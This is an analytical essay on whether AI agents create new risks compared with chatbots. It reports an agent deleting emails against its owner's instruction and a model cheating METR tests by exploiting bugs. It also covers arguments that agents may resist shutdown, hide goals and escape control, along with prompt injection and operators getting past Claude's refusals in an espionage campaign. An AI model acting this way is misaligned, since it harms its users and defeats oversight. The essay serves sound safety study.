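# Do autonomous AI agents pose new kinds of risk, or more of the risks chatbots already posed?

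## What separates an agent from a chatbot, and what would count as a new kind of risk

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, with limited human supervision, by using tools that let it run code, send messages, browse the web or operate other software. A chatbot answers messages and has no effect on the world unless a person acts on the answer. The same language model (a program that has learned from large quantities of text to produce more of it) can power both. They differ in the software that developers build around the model and in the permissions that users give it.

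Companies began to market agents of this type at the end of 2024. By then researchers had documented many risks of chatbots, including false statements, biased answers, leaks of private data and help for criminals. They disagree about whether agents create new kinds of risk or increase the existing ones, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as new.

### One mailbox, two assistants

Suppose the owner of a mailbox with several thousand unread emails asks an assistant to clear it. If the assistant is a chatbot, the owner pastes in messages, and the model suggests which to delete and drafts replies to the rest. The owner then deletes the messages and sends the replies. If the assistant is an agent with access to the account, it reads the messages, decides which to delete, deletes them and sends replies to the rest, possibly while the owner is away. An agent's autonomy is how much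 it decides and does without the owner's approval.

Something similar happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. The agent then started deleting emails from her real inbox. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Sources differ on the damage. An AI-generated summary in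 the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of emails were lost, while the Incident Database entry says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

A risk from agents differs in kind from the risks of chatbots if it passes at least one of these tests, and in degree if it passes none.

- Route: the harm needs a route that conversation lacks.
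- Safeguard: a safeguard that worked for chat stops working.
- Remedy: preventing or repairing the harm takes something other than what worked for chat.

A risk can be new by one test and not by another. Suppose an agent mistakes a hospital letter for advertising and throws it away. A chatbot could cause the same loss by advising a hurried owner to throw the letter away, so the risk is not new by the route test. It is new by the safeguard test, because the chatbot's owner has a chance to check the letter before discarding it and the agent's owner does not.

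A risk can also pass the route test but fail the safeguard test. An incoming email might contain hidden instructions to forward the owner's password resets to a stranger (a prompt injection). A chatbot that reads them may write a peculiar draft, but only a system that can send mail can complete the theft, so the risk passes the route test. If the owner must approve every outgoing message, however, the old safeguard is still there and the risk fails the safeguard test. Some risks fail all three tests. A thief who breaks into the provider's stored records finds private mail whether the assistant was a chatbot or an agent, and finding more of it with an agent is only a difference in degree.

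Yue's case is relevant to the remedy test because her safeguard was a typed instruction, which the agent lost. When a chatbot loses an instruction, it gives a bad answer that the user can ignore. With an agent, it is safer to have the mail software deny permission to delete messages, because that restriction holds even if the model loses the instruction.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent systems, distinguishes agents from chatbots by how directly they cause harm. Chatbots often do harm through people who act on their output, for instance by running malicious model-written code, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. Agents also inherit the fabrications, biases and data leaks of the models inside them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of the legal questions, divides the risks in much the same way and describes the new ones as potentially more concerning. But direct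 harm is not necessarily worse, since a website's owner suffers the same break-in whether a person or an agent ran the code.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Much of the research avoids a sharp line between chatbot and agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that increase it, particularly in combination:

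- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts over a long period.

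A literature review illustrates the difference. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes up the results. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer has to, or can, say which papers are relevant. The instruction "Clear my mailbox" is underspecified in the same way, because the user hasn't said what counts as clutter.

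Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. A factory robot may run for days without an operator, but it does only what its designers specified, so they call it autonomous but not agentic. They don't equate agency with faulty software either. Their concern includes systems that work as designed but still cause delayed or widespread harm, and they insist that people remain responsible for that harm.

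OpenAI took a similar position in 2023 in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), which draws no clear line between agents and a system like GPT-4. It describes systems by their "agenticness", which depends on how complex a system's goals and environment are, how well it adapts, and how far it can act with little supervision. The paper calls agenticness an "impact multiplier", meaning that as it increases, the effects of AI in general become more frequent and more pronounced, and arrive sooner. This makes the difference between agents and chatbots one of degree, but one of the paper's own examples fits that view poorly. A user asks for supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would only have made a silly suggestion.

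*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. Under that last condition, an assistant that empties the mailbox against instructions has failed at its function, even if it deleted the messages competently.

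*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) builds a profile of each system by grading it from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
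| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On these grades, moving from a chatbot to a tool-using agent is one step on three dimensions and none on generality. This looks like a small difference in degree partly because of how the categories are drawn. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones that the system influences only through human intermediaries, and physical ones with tangible objects. An agent that deletes email fits none of them well, because the mailbox is real but not physical, and the agent acts on it without a human intermediary. The scheme has no separate category for the change that the route test is meant to detect.

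Agency can be a matter of degree and still create new kinds of risk, because the scale grades systems, while the three tests apply to risks. An owner can check twenty proposed deletions a day with some care, but at two thousand a day, most owners will click "approve" without reading. Owner approval then stops working as a safeguard, even though the agent has changed only in how many deletions it proposes.

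### Tools, permissions and the user's role

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides evidence of how far the shift to action has gone. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting models to other software. The paper sorts them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. In the mailbox example, perception tools read the messages, reasoning tools sort them, and action tools delete or send them. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over the sixteen months.

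"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could count for 42,498 of the tools, and a downloaded tool may go unused. Most action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files. Stein defined the high-stakes group by how consequential decisions are in the occupations a tool supports. That group included a popular package that lets agents send email and manage permissions in Google's office software. Stein also argues that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave and the available tools determine whether the misbehaviour does damage, which applies to Yue's case.

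An agent can have a tool without having permission to use it unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from a Knight First Amendment Institute project, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from a system's capabilities. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A mailbox agent with full delete and send rights could run at any of these levels. Whether the hidden-text attack passes the safeguard test therefore depends partly on the level of autonomy the developer or owner chooses.

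### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, ordered by how much the model controls what a program does, and argues that developers should stop short of the highest. The paper comes from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems. This report adds the mailbox examples in the last column of the table.

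| Level | What the model controls | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Drafts a reply for the owner to read |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | Marks a message urgent, and the program files it |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Picks the archive command and the message |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Works through the inbox until it judges the job done |
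| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | Writes and runs its own program to empty the inbox |

Their next premise is that risk to people rises as users cede more control. To support it, they examine how rising levels of autonomy affect fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and truthfulness. Some risks, such as inaccuracy, come from the underlying model and grow as errors cascade through more steps. Efficiency can both improve and suffer, because an agent that does more saves time but can also leave more errors to find. For privacy, safety and security, they see only increasing risk. They draw on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and earlier research. They did not measure rates of harm at each level, so the premise is a reasoned judgement.

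They find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit at the top level, full autonomy. They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefits and harms.

Even if every level adds risk, that alone does not support the conclusion. It counts against multi-step agents compared with single tool calls, too, and would justify growing caution as readily as a ban at one level. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the top level differs from the four below it, where developers control the code an agent can access and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw, and might override human control altogether. The ban depends much more on this claim that a safeguard fails, which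 is a difference in kind, than on the general rise in risk.

The paper defines full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only creating and executing code. A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment would count as fully autonomous under the table but not under the definition. Software tools made up 90% of the downloads that Stein counted, so a ban based on the table could reach a large part of current use. The mailbox example shows that a ban could also be too narrow. An agent can delete email without writing code, so banning the top level would do nothing about a multi-step agent with the wrong permissions.

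Some supporters of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks) expect it to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds it, people should keep some control over it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy as a goal, except for a system whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited.

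### The International AI Safety Report

The broadest attempt at a shared assessment is a report series that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that agents might exacerbate some existing risks and would also likely bring new challenges for managing them. It gave four examples: users who do not know what their own agents are doing, agents that operate outside anyone's control, attackers who hijack agents, and complex effects when AI systems interact.

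The second edition, published in February 2026, substantially expanded the treatment of agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made managing agent risks a key research direction, after a year in which releases and autonomy levels had both risen.

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a difference of degree in a chapter's summary ("heightened reliability risks") and a difference of kind in a later heading of the same chapter ("novel reliability risks"). Both times, the reason they give is that agents act on their own, so people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure causes harm. By the tests above, that is a failed safeguard. Of the failures they list, fabricated facts, basic reasoning errors and trouble with unfamiliar inputs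 occur in all AI systems, while failures in using tools and in coordinating several agents are specific to agents. They caution that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability were few and lacked common standards.

The edition's most serious scenario is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it:

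- Capability: the system can undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight, carrying out long plans and resisting countermeasures.
- Propensity: it tends to use those abilities harmfully, because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend.
- Deployment environment: people have put it where it has the opening to do harm. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do.

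Some of the capabilities on their list, such as deception and persuasion, need only conversation. An agent differs most plainly from a chatbot in its deployment environment, and a chatbot that only drafts replies has very little of one. They also set aside a "passive" form of the scenario, in which people rely on AI so heavily that human control erodes. Chatbots could contribute to that without any tools.

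Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems did not meet the capability condition. Long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" because agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. This judgment is based on evidence published before December 2025, so it describes the agents of that time. In the same chapter, they report that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it more than tripled each year.

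The edition records disagreement about how likely loss of control is, without trying to settle it. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, and Bengio has argued separately that agents with long-term goals are a danger in their own right. Others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

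## Mistakes, hijacking and cyberattack when a model can act

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard for agents partly because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90% of such tasks. A chatbot that gives 100 answers at 99% accuracy also makes about one mistake, but a person can catch it before acting on it, while an agent may base its next step on the mistake.

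The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action. Agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information.

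### METR's time horizons

The standard measure of how long a task agents can manage is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

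Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, a figure Bengio and colleagues also report. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the strongest agents. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR, where Cotra works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how METR treated cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test to find the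 expected answer.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

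METR does not consider any of the three Sol figures robust, and it warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this task set is unreliable. In January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had human completion times that were measured rather than estimated.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom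 America, 2026).

The same proportional increase in the time horizon also represents different amounts of progress depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

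### From a coin flip to a reliable worker

Few people would give their mailbox to an assistant that succeeds half the time, so the horizon at higher success rates is more relevant to safety. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

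success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Setting success to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of about 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues had measured a bigger drop. Their agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, where Ord's formula predicts about three times. Later analyses fitted a curve with an extra parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

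success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's original model when κ equals 1. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an estimate that κ is 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The table compares the two versions for an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

| | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
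|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | about 1.5 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 16% |

The correction makes agents look better on very long tasks and worse at the high reliability levels that unsupervised work requires. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

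*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also argues that the curves can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The average failure rate could seem to fall with length even if each task's rate were constant, provided some tasks were much harder for the agent than others. The long tasks it completed would mostly be ones that suited it. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. METR gives some evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner can learn not to give an agent tasks it always fails, but tasks with mixed results are harder to guard against because, as Yue found, a successful trial doesn't show that the next run will succeed.

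### Are agents too unreliable to be dangerous?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would promote agents all year but that they would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. In his August 2025 essay *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, he argued that agents imitate the words people use when doing a task without understanding what the actions do, and that they have many chances to go wrong in a task with many steps. If he is right, agents too unreliable to book a trip are also unlikely to carry out a long plan against their owners.

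The METR figures count against this as a forecast of what agents could do by the end of 2026, at least in software. But OpenAI's internal data partly supports Marcus. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents performed in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

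Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to compare real work with METR's trend. Faisal gives the resulting 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The comparison depends on what employees ask for, because no agent could reach 80% at any length if more than one in five requests were impossible. Even so, the gap is too large to assume that an agent with a week-long horizon on tests can be left alone for a week at work.

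An agent's unreliability protects people only from harms that require many successful steps in a row. An agent with permission to delete an inbox can do so with one wrong action. Marcus himself made a similar point in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (2025), written with the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, which warned about the access people were giving coding agents. After 2026, his case about unreliability is weaker against fears of long autonomous operations but stronger as an argument for limiting permissions, because people now give agents more work and the agents still often fail at the messy parts.

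Developers describe the same problem. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers, from different product teams, who had worked on the risks of their own agents. Nineteen raised inaccuracy, which they said agents made worse because errors compound over many steps. Ten worried that the systems their agents could reach could be attacked or damaged, and eight that agents might break their rules. One said the rules given to an agent "are not really constraints". IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged another developer's agent for trying to delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files.

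The developers' controls included human approval, restricted access and narrower tasks. Many of these made the product less of an agent, and the developers had no reliable way to check whether they were effective. The interviews record what developers at one company worry about, so they can't show how often agents fail. They do suggest that most mistakes, like the discarded hospital letter, are new by the safeguard test but not by the route test. The remedy also changes, because many of these controls limit what the system can do instead of correcting its answers.

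### Why a model can be hijacked by what it reads

Unlike a mistake, a prompt injection, such as the email asking for the owner's password resets, requires an attacker. A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the text of an email as one continuous sequence, and predicts what should come next from all of it. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give more weight to some of them, but the labels are also text that the model has to interpret. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

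Older software has had a similar problem. Attackers could type database commands into a web form, and a badly written site would run them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because their usefulness depends on following instructions written in ordinary language.

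Chatbots have this weakness too, but planted text in a chatbot can only mislead the reader, while an agent may act on it. Agents also routinely read pages and emails from strangers, which gives attackers more chances. Syed and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injected text hijacked a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. That model is now old, so the rate isn't a reliable estimate for current ones.

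Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that autonomy extends the risks of chat "in qualitatively new ways". They add in the same passage that the risks are not exclusive to agents, but that their severity and reach are substantially greater. Both statements can be true under the route test, because agents open a new path from a planted sentence to a stolen file through a weakness that models already had.

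Attackers can sometimes hijack an assistant that isn't sold as an agent. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and mail. A specially written email could make it expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. This was possible because the assistant had access to the data and a means of passing it on. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

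The programmer Simon Willison turned this into a practical rule in a 2025 essay on what he called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data through an AI system that combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, such as emails or web pages that anyone can write;
- a way to send data out.

Removing any one of the three blocks the theft, even if the model still obeys the planted text. The mailbox agent has all three by default, because it can read private email, receive messages from strangers, and send messages itself. But the rule covers only theft. A planted instruction to delete every message would work even if the agent couldn't send data out, so its power to delete needs a separate limit.

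Hijacking therefore passes the remedy test more clearly than mistakes do. Making the model less error-prone helps with both, but it is a weak defence against a determined attacker, who can keep rewording a message until one version works. A restriction outside the model still applies however the message is worded.

In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert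 says*, November 2026).

In Segal's account, the new element was that the victim had given a piece of software access worth stealing. Whether the theft involved a new kind of risk depends on how the attackers took over the tool. If they used planted text, they exploited a route that ordinary software lacks. If they used a stolen login, the tool was one more privileged account, which companies have had to protect for decades. Either way, the attackers also relied on deceiving people, as the sham interviews show.

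### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Attackers can also use agents of their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators got around the model's refusals partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

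Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out "80–90% of tactical operations independently", as quoted in the online summary *GTG-1002*. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a system to breaking in. The figure covers the steps of the attacks, so it leaves out much of the planning of the campaign and the building of the system that directed the agents. Press accounts often dropped that qualification. For example, Underhill (2025) wrote of "up to 90% of intrusion activity" in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*.

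Anthropic said that the agent, Claude, often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. In a November 2025 Ars Technica report, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned why models that often refuse or frustrate everyone else would cooperate so much with attackers. Others compared the agent to hacking toolkits that had automated parts of attacks for years. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account. The 80–90% estimate comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and holds the records. Its admission of errors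 makes the report more believable but doesn't confirm the percentage.

Evidence from 2026 shows attackers using AI more, but not how much agents do on their own. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Malpedia, a malware library run by a German research institute, lists one attacker group label for Anthropic's espionage report and 37 for the company's September 2026 misuse report. The increase suggests wider misuse or better detection, but the labels don't show how many cases involved agents.

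### Faster attacks or a different kind of attacker

One argument that agents change cyberattacks only in degree is that the techniques are familiar. The espionage group mostly used standard tools against ordinary weaknesses, and the defences are still installing updates, limiting access and watching for intruders. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, a 2026 opinion article on the hype around superintelligence, Gebru and Bender argue that recent hacking incidents resulted from poor security. They object to talk of "runaway models" because it shifts responsibility from companies to their products.

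The opposing argument is that agents reduce the skilled labour an attack requires. Breaking into a network used to take hours of a skilled person's attention, even with a chatbot to write some of the code, and there were never enough such people to attack every weak system. If an agent does 80–90% of the work, the same staff can run roughly five to ten times as many operations. An agent's unreliability also harms an attacker less than it harms someone who uses an agent on their own accounts. Failed attempts can alert defenders, but they don't delete the attacker's own email, and the attacker can try other targets. With a 5% chance of success per target and 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is about 92%.

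Five or ten times as many attacks is still a difference in degree under the route test, and Gebru and Bender's point about poor security applies to the remedy. The result of the safeguard test is less clear. A small clinic with outdated software may have been safe mainly because no skilled attacker thought it worth a week's work, and cheap agents remove that protection. But criminals were already removing it with automated scanning and ready-made ransomware, so agents continue an existing process.

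The case for a new kind of risk would be much stronger if agents let unskilled people do what only experts could do before. The espionage campaign shows only that agents saved labour for a capable group, which could build a system to direct them and recognise false results. The campaign also depended on a commercial service, which let Anthropic notice the activity and close the accounts. If an attacker ran a downloaded model on private machines, no provider would be watching, so defenders would have to detect the intrusion on the victim's own network.

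## Whether long-term goals make agents a separate danger

In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and the agent did most of the work. Some researchers think agents could also become dangerous without an attacker, because training may give them long-term goals that conflict with human control. In this sense, a system has a goal if it keeps acting to bring about a particular result and changes its approach when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings or is conscious.

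### The argument in four steps

1. Developers train agents by rewarding success at long tasks.
2. A system that is good at long tasks pursues goals.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without a shutdown.
4. A capable enough system would therefore resist people who tried to correct it or switch it off.

If this is right, the risk is new by the safeguard test, because people fall back on switching a system off when other safeguards fail.

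Few people dispute the first step in the argument, that training makes agents better at long tasks. Reinforcement learning, a standard training method, has a system try many approaches and strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Customers pay for agents that finish longer tasks, so developers reward that, and the length of tasks agents can complete has grown as a result.

The second step is harder to assess because "pursues goals" can mean two things. An agent fixing a software bug pursues a goal, but it may have no aim beyond the fix. The argument needs a goal that lasts long enough for a shutdown to interfere with it, and that differs from what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a system could acquire the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers reward something that only approximates what they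 want. If they reward a mailbox agent for a low count of unread messages, it can succeed by deleting everything. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. For example, an agent rewarded for good work might instead learn to avoid complaints, and the difference may not show until it finds a way to hide its mistakes.

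The third step comes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that preserving itself and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and no chance if its owner switches it off. If it tries to prevent the shutdown and has a 10% chance of succeeding, its chance of reaching the goal rises from zero to 9%. But if a better agent with the same goal will take over and has a 95% chance of reaching it, accepting the shutdown serves the goal better. The agent also has no incentive to resist if it will finish the task before the shutdown, or if obeying its owner is part of the goal. The third step therefore holds for many goals, but developers could in principle choose goals for which it fails.

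The conclusion also requires the system to have ability and opportunity, which are two of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and Cohen's paper adds that a system too weak to win a conflict would do better to hide its goal and behave well until it was stronger. If so, a system's good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

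In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues base a proposed ban on this problem. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are among the co-authors. They focus on "long-term planning agents", which developers design to make plans and prefer those that best advance a goal over a long period. An agent that maximises reward would benefit from taking control of the reward from the people who administer it, if it had the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

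A test for this tendency is dangerous if it gives a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape human control, but if the opportunity is fake, the agent may recognise that and behave well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that regulators know who is building what.

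The dilemma applies only to agents capable enough to tell a test from real use and to do serious damage in real use. Tests of weaker agents can still reveal a lot, so regulators would have to decide where to draw the line. A limit on computing power is an obvious choice, but a developer can make an agent more capable by letting the same model work for longer. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the extent of their autonomous operations instead. It also describes a simpler way for an agent to pass a test, by acting harmlessly until a set date when its developer will already have released it.

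### Scientist AI

Bengio and Cohen (2025) attribute the danger to agency itself, which they treat as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances, because they cannot act on the world. Bengio and Cohen propose a system called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence but remove most of the goal-directedness and affordances.

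A Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote what they did. Given an email saying that the owner's bank account will close tonight, it would estimate the probability that the bank sent it and the probability that a thief did.

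Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why such a system should have no goals in the world:

- Its training would reward accurate probabilities and would not depend on what its answers cause to happen.
- The training objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which they say tend to become more deceptive with more computing power.
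- It could answer as if it didn't exist. A published election forecast can change how people vote, so a forecaster that took its own influence into account could make its predictions come true. A Scientist AI would forecast the result in an imagined world without its forecast.

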